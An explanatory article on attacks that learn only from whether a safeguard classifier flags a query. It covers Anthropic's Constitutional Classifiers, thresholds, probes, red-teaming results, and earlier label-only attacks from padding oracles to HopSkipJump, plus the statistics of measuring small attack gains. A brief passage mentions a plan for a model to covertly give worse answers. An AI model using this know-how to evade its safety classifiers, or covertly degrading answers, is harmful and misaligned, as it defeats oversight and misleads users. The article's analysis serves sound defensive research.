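# Attacks on classifier-guarded language models that learn only from whether a query is flagged

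## How classifiers guard language models and what an outsider sees

A large language model writes text one small unit, or token, at a time, on nearly any subject. The companies that sell access to such models want to withhold a few kinds of help, above all with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have added a second model, called a safeguard classifier, that reads the user's input, the language model's output or the whole exchange and blocks what it judges harmful. A verdict of "harmful" is called a flag.

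Some attacks on guarded models rely on flag-only feedback, meaning that the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged each query. The attacker uses software to alter the query and resend it many thousands of times, checking each time whether it was flagged. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that this kind of search can succeed against deployed classifiers. The difficulty depends on how developers build the guard and how much users can see of how it works.

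### Two barriers

As a first barrier, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests in its own words, but many jailbreak prompts get past this training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of its first classifier system, describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its refusal training but no classifier, refused 14% of the prompts.

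The second barrier is the safeguard classifier, a separate model with a single task and no need to be helpful. Tricks that work on the main model may not work on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that several well-known jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers were missing from the successful attacks on their guarded model. Attackers had more success when they reworded the forbidden question to look harmless.

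### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude, Anthropic's model, how snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless but closely related to dangerous topics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives captopril as an example of this difficulty, because the drug's developers had to isolate venom components that crash a person's blood pressure.

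The classifier checks the question before the model starts to answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of the chat application, the checks also cover files, web search results, stored memory and anything else the model takes in. A document that the student attached could therefore set off a flag.

If the classifier flags the request at this point, the model never starts answering. A developer using the programming interface gets an ordinary response that contains a "refusal" marker instead of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response in the current version usually also includes a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and a one-sentence explanation. Someone using the chat application sees a notice that a less capable model has taken over, or a paused conversation if they have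 turned off automatic switching. Anthropic blocks a few kinds of request outright, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and no other model answers them.

A request that passes the input check goes to the main model, which may still decline because of its training, in which case the user gets a refusal in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another page for developers, distinguishes this from a classifier's refusal, and both from the error code for an invalid request. An outsider can therefore usually tell whether the classifier or the main model refused a query.

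The service sends text to the user as the model produces it, so screening continues while the model writes. After every token, the 2025 output classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the stream once that estimate passed a set value, leaving the user with a partial answer. The cut has to come promptly because the service can't take back text the user has already seen. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, and a reported attack that at first looked completely successful turned out to depend on that bug.

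Users cannot see some of the screening. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks after they happen. A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

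### Thresholds and false positives

Internally a classifier computes a score, and the yes-or-no verdict comes afterwards. Write $s(x)$ for the score of an exchange $x$, between 0 (surely harmless) and 1 (surely harmful). The developer picks a threshold $\theta$, and the system applies the rule

$$\text{flag}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

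When text is streamed, the outcome depends on the highest score so far, because one flag ends the answer. The decision boundary, where the score equals $\theta$, separates the inputs that the classifier flags from those it lets through.

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful exchanges (false negatives) but flag more harmless ones (false positives). Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For instance, on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the guarded system could flag at most half a percentage point more than the unguarded one.

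Where to set the limit is a commercial and political question as much as a technical one. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that typing "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope, retrained the classifier, and measured about 85% fewer biology-related switches. It still keeps what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier flags even though they are very probably benign. An attacker trying to evade the classifier therefore faces a decision boundary that lies some distance inside the range of harmless requests.

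### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system takes its name from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules for what content is permitted and forbidden. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write large numbers of requests and answers for each category. They then translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and added a pool of harmless text. They trained two language models on the resulting data, one to screen inputs and one to screen outputs. The developer can cover a new threat by writing new rules and generating new data, without waiting for real attacks to learn from.

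The target was the universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and brings out detailed, specific harmful information. They focus on it because a dangerous project takes many steps, and a novice would need correct help with nearly all of them. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker is likely to fail at some step. In their toy model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and partial answers count for nothing, the attacker succeeds at ten steps in a row about 0.6% of the time.

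The researchers tested a prototype by red-teaming, or paying people to try to break it. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, which is too much for commercial use.

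A second, more practical version produced the better-known figures. It cut the jailbreak success rate on the 10,000 machine-generated prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations, not a statistically significant difference). These are good results, but the attacks were a fixed set that could not adapt to the defence.

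In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that an automatic grader had told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is more feedback than a real attacker could count on. Anthropic had also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary service it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

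### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the older design and found that its split into two classifiers was a weakness. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces across a longer text, for the main model to put together. They could also have the model answer in a disguised vocabulary that a classifier could not understand without seeing the question. Such attacks can make the model's answers less accurate. Two of them cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on a set of very hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two figures worried the team, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

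Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with its input. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but increased the computation needed by about 50%.

The second change, a two-stage cascade, offset the added computation. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only what looks suspicious to a better one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage takes only a little computing time and the user never notices it, so the first stage can flag traffic more readily.

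In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, as it writes each token. The probe takes a weighted sum of these to produce a score, which requires almost no extra work because the activations already exist. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. A single odd token can raise the score sharply, so they smooth it over neighbouring tokens. When the smoothed score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the second-stage classifier also reads the exchange, and the decision is based on a roughly equal blend of the two scores. The blend works better than either score alone because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different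 mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In these figures, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "serious vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version and found no jailbreak that got all eight answered at that level.

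At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement. The three newer systems together yielded eight, when about nineteen would be expected at the old rate. This is fair evidence that the new approach is better, but the counts are too small to rank the three systems against each other, especially as the team changed the prize rules and half the questions along the way. Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

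Anthropic's public summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these two figures measure different things. The 0.38% in the 2025 paper was an increase over what the unguarded model already refused, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, the reduction is about a third. The reduction in added computation is much clearer, from 23.7% to roughly 1% according to the summary.

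OpenAI uses a similar layout. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first model that only decides whether a conversation concerns biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute.

### What an attacker can learn from a query

An attacker who has the classifier's weights, the numbers that define it, can compute a gradient. The gradient shows whether a small change to each element of the input would raise or lower the score, and how fast. One calculation yields thousands of numbers that together show how to lower the score, which is more information than any other form of feedback provides.

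The next signal is the confidence score, $s(x)$ in the rule above. This single number per query doesn't show an attacker how to change the query, but it lets them compare two versions of an attack even when the classifier flags both. Providers keep the score from customers but sometimes give it to testers they trust. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave red-teamers from the American and British government institutes direct access to classifier scores, and reports that such real-time data sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities.

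An attacker without access to weights, gradients or scores faces a black box, a system that outsiders can observe only through its responses. Written replies still help a lot. From a reply, the attacker can see that the model misread the question, answered half of it, or refused over one word, and can adjust. This feedback mostly concerns the first barrier, though, because when the classifier stops a query before any output, the attacker has no reply to read.

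This leaves an outsider with only the flag, a single bit. Anthropic's API once came close to this. An earlier version of its *Handle streaming refusals* warned developers that a classifier's refusal carried no further message. Refusals now include a category and an explanation, which, along with their timing, give an outsider somewhat more information. They still don't show how far the score was above the threshold, which is what an attacker most needs to know to improve an attack step by step.

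Anthropic briefly planned to show even less by having Fable 5 give worse answers, without notice, to requests that seemed aimed at building competing models. Understanding AI reports that researchers protested that they could no longer trust or measure the model. Within about a day, Anthropic replaced the plan with a visible switch to another model.

Most automated attacks repeatedly propose a small change, measure whether it helped, and keep it if it did. Flag-only feedback makes the measuring difficult. If the flagging threshold is 0.5 and a small change lowers an attack's score from 0.97 to 0.94, an attacker who sees scores keeps the change, but one who sees only flags gets "flagged" both times and cannot tell the improvement from a change that did nothing. The flag is a step function of the score, flat on both sides of the threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide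 methods that rely on slopes.

Davies and colleagues note that earlier automated methods relied on gradients or scores, so they do not carry over to deployed systems that reveal neither. An attacker whose query scores far above the threshold can try thousands of variations and be flagged every time, even when some of them lower the score. The provider also records each flag, and enough of them can get an account banned.

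## Searching with yes-or-no answers before language models

A small change to a query near the decision boundary can reverse the answer. An attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers can combine what they learn from each one. Since the late 1990s, researchers have used this approach to decrypt messages, get past spam filters and fool image classifiers.

### Padding oracles

In cryptography, an oracle is a part of a system that answers an attacker's questions, usually by accident. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) described attacks that relied on an error message. Many protocols encrypted messages in blocks of a fixed length, such as 16 bytes, and filled any empty space at the end with padding in a set format. In a common format, one empty byte got the value 1, two empty bytes both got the value 2, and so on. The receiving server decrypted the message,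 checked the padding and usually returned an error if the format was wrong. Anyone could therefore send the server an altered message and learn one bit about its decrypted contents.

Suppose an attacker has intercepted an encrypted message but has no key. In CBC, the encryption mode Vaudenay studied, changing a byte in one encrypted block changes the byte at the same position in the next block after decryption. The attacker takes the last byte of the block before the one they want to read and tries all 256 possible values in turn. When the server accepts the padding, the last decrypted byte is almost certainly 1, and the attacker can calculate its original value from the change. They then make that byte decrypt to 2 and look for the value that makes the byte before it decrypt to 2 as well.

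An attacker can recover a 16-byte block in at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ queries, because the server's padding check lets them determine one byte at a time. Guessing all 16 bytes at once, also with one-bit answers, could take $256^{16}$ queries, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

This kind of leak was hard to close. Developers changed their software to stop it from revealing whether the padding was valid, but in 2013 an attack called Lucky Thirteen recovered the same bit from small differences in response time.

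### Learning a spam filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how a spammer could learn enough about a filter to get past it. The spammer opens a test account behind the filter, sends messages to it and notes which ones arrive. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and wants to get an ideal sales pitch past the filter while adding or disguising as few words as possible.

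The filters were linear. Each feature of a message, such as the presence of a certain word, has a weight, and the filter blocks the message if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold $T$. Writing $w$ for the list of weights and $x$ for the list of features, the filter blocks the message when

$$w \cdot x > T.$$

The spammer begins by changing the blocked message into the permitted one, one feature at a time, and sends a query after each change. The verdict must switch at some point, and the feature changed just before the switch must have nonzero weight. With $n$ features, this takes at most $n$ queries.

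If features can take any numerical value, the spammer adjusts the feature they have found until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, then moves each of the other features until the verdict changes. A feature that has to move half as far has twice the weight. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that the resulting message is only slightly worse for the spammer than the best possible one.

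Words are harder because they are either present or absent, so the spammer can't place a message as close to the boundary as they like. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. But the spammer can succeed without knowing the weights. The spammer starts from the permitted message and repeatedly undoes one of its differences from the ideal pitch, or replaces two differences with one, keeping each edit that still gets through. If every change counts equally, the final message needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one.

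Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With 1,000 random words, it took about 23,000 and 9,000. More than half of the final messages had at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other that never found a first useful word, although the spammer could often fix this by starting from a different pair of messages.

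### The Boundary Attack

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered in a way that people hardly notice but that makes a classifier mislabel it. Most early methods for making these examples needed gradients, confidence scores, or a substitute model trained to resemble the target. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a label-only attack, which uses only the classifier's final answer.

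The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original image, then gradually makes it look more like the original. If any wrong label will do, the starting image can be random noise. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, they start from a real picture that has that label. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a dalmatian and moved it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled the image "dalmatian".

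In each round, the software makes a small random move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and keeps the result if the label stays wrong. Along a flat stretch of boundary, about half of the random moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too large for the local shape of the boundary, and the software shortens them.

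The attacker can calculate the distance to the original without sending any queries. That distance is a graded measure of progress, so the attacker needs the classifier only to check whether a move is allowed. Lowd and Meek's spammer could likewise count the changed words without sending queries.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack found alterations about as small as the best gradient-based methods did. It needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, compared with 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations for one strong gradient-based method. Most of the queries made refinements too small to see, and far fewer were enough to produce a change that people would barely notice. The attack also worked on two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognised brands and celebrities, though most of the alterations were larger and some left visible noise.

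Label-only attacks also got past defences that had seemed strong. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, mainly by making the gradients vanish. But it had barely moved the decision boundary, and Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger alterations to fool the defended models than undefended ones.

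### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards failed trial moves, although they provide some information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the failures as well as the successes. Each round of the method, usually called HopSkipJump, finds the boundary, estimates which way it faces and takes a step.

It finds the boundary by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The search runs along a straight line from the misclassified image, at position 0, to the original, at position 1. At position 0.5, every pixel is the average of the two images. For example, the label might become correct at position 0.7, which the attacker doesn't know. A query at 0.5 then returns a wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0.5 and 1. A query at 0.75 returns the correct label, and queries at 0.625 and 0.6875 return wrong ones,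 so the boundary lies between 0.6875 and 0.75.

Those four answers narrowed the search to a sixteenth of the line. After $n$ answers the remaining interval is $1/2^n$ of the line, so ten answers locate the boundary to one part in 1,024 and twenty to about one part in a million. Testing evenly spaced positions in order could take up to 1,023 queries to reach the precision that bisection reaches in ten. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection still finds one of the crossings.

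The second stage estimates the direction that leads most directly from the boundary into the misclassified region. Let $\phi(x)$ be $+1$ if the classifier gets image $x$ wrong and $-1$ if it gets it right. From the current image $x_t$, the software makes $B$ small moves of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ and calculates

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b .$$

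The attack keeps the directions that lead to a wrong label, reverses the others, and combines them all. The sideways parts tend to cancel, while the parts that point into the misclassified region add up. For example, suppose images have only two pixels, so that each image is a point on a sheet of paper. If the boundary is horizontal and the misclassified region is above it, the true direction is straight up.

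| Random direction (right, up) | Label | $\phi$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | wrong | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | wrong | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | correct | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.28, −0.96) | correct | −1 | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Average | | | (−0.13, 0.79) |

Four yes-or-no answers give a direction about 9 degrees from straight up. The direction is much harder to estimate for real images. The photographs that Chen and colleagues used contain 150,528 colour values each. For a flat boundary, a rough calculation gives an error of about 89 degrees after 100 tests, and an error of 90 degrees would mean the estimate held no information. The estimate is still several times better than a single random guess, and the software reduces the sampling error by using larger batches in later rounds.

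The estimate works only close to the boundary. Deep inside the misclassified region, every test returns a wrong label, so every $\phi$ is $+1$ and the formula averages random directions. Chen and colleagues proved that at the boundary the expected estimate approaches the true direction as $\delta$ shrinks. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so one answer tends to be more common than the other. To reduce the resulting noise, Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer from each $\phi$.

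In the third stage, the software moves the image in the estimated direction. In round $t$, it first tries a step equal to the image's distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$, and halves the step until the classifier mislabels the moved image. It then bisects towards the original again and reaches the boundary at a different point, which is closer to the original if the estimate was good enough.

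Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The table gives the typical change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, converted from the median distances they report.

| Goal and method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, Boundary Attack | 24 | 21 | 1.8 |
| Any wrong label, HopSkipJump | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
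| A chosen wrong label, Boundary Attack | 58 | 54 | 27 |
| A chosen wrong label, HopSkipJump | 47 | 25 | 7.2 |

HopSkipJump needed 5,000 queries to match what the Boundary Attack achieved with about 20,000. Making the classifier output a chosen label still took many more queries than making it output any wrong label, and on ImageNet the method was still improving at the limit of 25,000 queries per image. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 25,000 queries would have taken about 14 minutes and 1.2 million about 11 hours. Chen and colleagues noted that a provider might also treat a burst of similar queries as fraud.

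Later methods mostly changed how the search picks its directions. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests three of them, including SurFree and RayS. SurFree treats the boundary as flat, and RayS replaces the continuous search for the nearest boundary with a discrete one. *PopSkipJump* (2021) extends HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are partly random. Researchers are still studying attacks that aim for a chosen label, as in *GuidedRay* (2026).

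### Why the method does not carry over to guarded language models

These image attacks rely on arbitrarily small changes to the input. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by 1%. Replacing a single word may change a safeguard classifier's score a lot or hardly at all, and there may be no word that changes it by an amount in between.

Bisection is similarly hard to apply to text. An image classifier can label the average of two photographs, which is just a blurry photograph, but there is no natural midpoint between a question about the history of captopril and a request for help with a weapon. Mixing words from both would mostly produce nonsense, and an attacker would learn little about either prompt from whether the nonsense was flagged.

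Some researchers get around this by bisecting in a different space. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) attacks classifiers of structured records, such as database rows, by representing the records as points in a numerical space and bisecting there. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes an investigator who audits a text classifier from its labels alone, using software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and back. The conversion back into sentences is partly random, so the resulting sentence may not match the intended point exactly.

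The lack of a starting point is a more serious obstacle. Brendel and colleagues called finding one "trivial in most cases", and for image classifiers it is, because an image of random noise that gets the wrong label already counts as a crude success. Against a safeguard classifier, the search has to start from a request that is both harmful and unflagged. An attacker can easily write a request that meets either condition alone, but one that meets both is already a jailbreak, or most of one.

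The attacker could instead copy Lowd and Meek's spammer by starting with a harmless question and editing it towards the forbidden one until the classifier flags it. Against a good classifier, the last version to get through is still harmless. Anthropic's safety margin makes that even more likely. The attacker also has no equivalent of pixel distance or a count of changed words for measuring how much harmful help a request would bring. Unlike an image attack, which has to work on only one image, a universal jailbreak has to work on many different requests.

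### Label-only attacks on ordinary text classifiers

Label-only searches can work on text even though it is discrete. Many such attacks target classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, or that sort news by topic. Most replace words with synonyms until the label changes, then restore as much of the original wording as they can.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these attacks on 500 texts from each of four collections, with limits on the number of queries per text. The table shows the results against BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often use for classification.

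| Texts | Success with the smallest budget | Success with the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91% (50 queries) | 95% (150 queries) |
| News items | 78% (100 queries) | 88% (300 queries) |
| Yelp reviews | 97% (200 queries) | 99.6% (600 queries) |
| Long film reviews | 87% (400 queries) | 93% (1,000 queries) |

They also used larger language models as classifiers, all much less capable than the best models of 2026. With the smallest budgets, the attacks changed the label of 72% of short film reviews and 51% of Yelp reviews when the classifier was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rates were higher for two open models from 2023, at between 63% and 97%.

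Guo and colleagues gave all the label-only methods in the comparison the same starting procedure, which swaps random words for synonyms until the label changes. The methods therefore have the same success rate and differ only in what they do next. On short film reviews with 50 queries, the new method left 14% of the words changed, while the others left between 22% and 31%. The success rates show how easily random synonyms can change these classifiers' answers, but reveal little about the quality of the search that follows.

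Attacks that could see confidence scores succeeded less often at the smallest query budgets. TextFooler, for example, changed the label of only 14% of short film reviews within 50 queries. It uses the scores to rank words by importance before replacing any, and it needs about 110 queries on average for these reviews. A method built around scores can use up a small budget before it starts replacing words, so its lower success rate doesn't mean that scores are less informative than labels.

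Some of the successes are not real, because the new wording changes the review's meaning. Ten volunteers judged 50 altered reviews from each method and collection, made with the middle budget. For the new method, their answers matched the original label for 91% of long film reviews but only 70% of short ones. If the volunteers were right, the classifier's new answer was correct for about 30% of the short reviews, and the success rate at that budget would fall from 94% to about 66%. Part of the gap may be ordinary disagreement about labels, since GPT-4o matched the original label on only 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews.

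*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text rather than a misclassified one. It looks for the few words that keep the label from changing, by changing the other words at random and counting how often the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the label almost always stayed the same as long as "great" and "character" were left unchanged. The attack then replaces those words first. Liang and colleagues report that, with a limit of 100 queries per text, it did better than seven earlier label-only attacks.

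This method works only if random edits sometimes change the label, so it may not remove the need for a starting point, which is hard to find with a guarded language model. Before it starts, it masks random words in each text and drops any text whose label almost never changes. It would probably drop a plainly harmful request that scores far above a safeguard classifier's threshold.

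## Why small gains in attack strength are hard to measure

An attacker who improves an attack step by step must check after each change whether the attack got stronger. An attack's strength is its probability of passing the classifier over a stated set of test requests. Suppose the original attack passes 0.1% of the time, a slightly stronger version passes 0.12% and a slightly weaker one passes 0.08%, and the attacker tries each on 100 requests. The chance that the classifier flags all 100 is 90% for the original, 89% for the stronger version and 92% for the weaker one. About three times in four, the classifier flags all 300 requests, and the attacker can't tell which version to keep.

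People who test safeguards face the same difficulty. A developer wants to know whether a retrained classifier stops slightly more attacks than the old one, but if both stop nearly all of them, a test of ordinary size will probably show no difference.

### The information in one flag

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. It is also the most that the outcome can reveal on average, since people learn little from a result they could have predicted. For a query that passes with probability $p$, the entropy of the verdict is

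$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At a 50% pass rate this is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. At 0.1% it is

$$0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.00144 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

At the lower rate, an attacker needs about 88 queries to match the entropy of a single query at the higher one.

The verdict's entropy is only an upper limit on how much the attacker can learn from it about whether the attack got stronger, because the verdict also depends on other things, such as which requests the attacker happened to try. Calculating the actual amount requires a model of how attack strength affects the verdict.

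### A logistic model of attack strength

Let $s$ be the strength of an attack and $d$ the difficulty of the test cases, the requests on which the attacker tries it. A common assumption is that the chance of passing depends only on the gap between the two:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-d)}}.$$

Exam designers use the same formula, called the Rasch model, with a student's ability in place of $s$ and a question's difficulty in place of $d$. When strength equals difficulty, the attack passes half the time. Rearranging the formula gives

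$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s - d.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of passing, so the model measures strength in log-odds. An attack with a 0.1% pass rate is 6.9 units short of an even chance.

To see how much one result reveals about $s$, compare the signal with the noise. The signal is how much the pass rate moves when strength changes. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p),$$

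so a small gain $\delta$ raises the pass rate by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The noise is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, which is also $p(1-p)$. Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown number, is the square of the signal divided by the noise:

$$I(s) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

The signal, $p(1-p)$, is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At a 0.1% pass rate it is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. Individual results are less noisy at the low rate, since nearly every query is flagged, but this doesn't make up for the weaker signal. The signal and the noise variance both shrink by a factor of 250. Because the formula squares the signal, the information also shrinks by a factor of 250.

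Information from independent tests adds up, so after $n$ tests with pass rate $p$, the standard error of the estimated strength is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With 1,000 tests, the standard error is 0.06 at a 50% pass rate and 1.0 at 0.1%. A gain of 0.2 would therefore be easy to detect at a 50% pass rate but undetectable at 0.1%.

### How many tests a small gain takes

Suppose a change adds 0.2 to an attack's strength, which multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The attacker tries the old version on one random sample of $n$ cases and the new version on another. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the power). If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates, the usual formula for the size of each sample, or arm, is

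$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

If the old version passes half the time, the new one passes 54.98% of the time, and

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.2500 + 0.2475}{0.0498^2} \approx 1{,}600.$$

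If the old version passes 0.1% of the time, the new one passes 0.1221% of the time, and

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.000999 + 0.001220}{0.0002211^2} \approx 356{,}000.$$

The same gain in strength takes over 200 times as many queries to detect. The table adds two pass rates in between.

| Pass rate before the change | Pass rate after | Entropy of one flag (bits) | Fisher information | Tests per arm |
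|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.98% | 1 | 0.25 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 11.95% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1.22% | 0.08 | 0.0099 | 36,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.122% | 0.011 | 0.001 | 356,000 |

Most of the 356,000 queries contribute little to the comparison, which depends on roughly 356 passes for the old version and 435 for the new one. An attacker who stopped at 1,600 queries per arm would expect about two passes from each version. The stronger version would get more passes 46% of the time, the weaker one 32%, and they would tie 22% of the time.

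Safeguard testers can apply the same formula to rates of harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model, at the same power and significance level. The eight public test suites in that paper have 250 to 2,100 prompts each, so they would detect this halving only 15% to 59% of the time, even though it is a much bigger change than the one in the worked example.

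### Testing near the threshold

Researchers who study hearing and vision ran into this problem long ago. In a typical experiment, the researcher plays tones at different volumes and asks a listener whether they heard each one. The share of "yes" answers rises with volume along an S-shaped curve, much like the logistic one. The researcher learns almost nothing about the threshold from tones that the listener always or never hears. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, lists wasting trials on such tones among the faults of the classical methods, in which the experimenter often chose the volumes in advance.

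In the staircase method, the experimenter lowers the volume after each "yes" and raises it after each "no". A listener might hear tones at 40, 35 and 30 decibels, miss one at 25, hear 30 again and miss 25 again. The volume soon hovers around the level that the listener hears half the time, where each answer is most informative. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) recommends continuing until the direction has reversed at least six or eight times. The experimenter then averages the volumes at the reversals to estimate the threshold.

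A staircase is efficient because it estimates only one point on the curve. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, measuring the whole curve accurately may take more than 100 trials at each of five or more volumes. Experimenters can also aim for other points. If they lower the volume only after two correct answers in a row and raise it after any mistake, the staircase settles at a success rate $p$ of 70.7%, where $p^2 = 0.5$. Treutwein notes that the further the target rate is from one half, the more trials the experiment needs.

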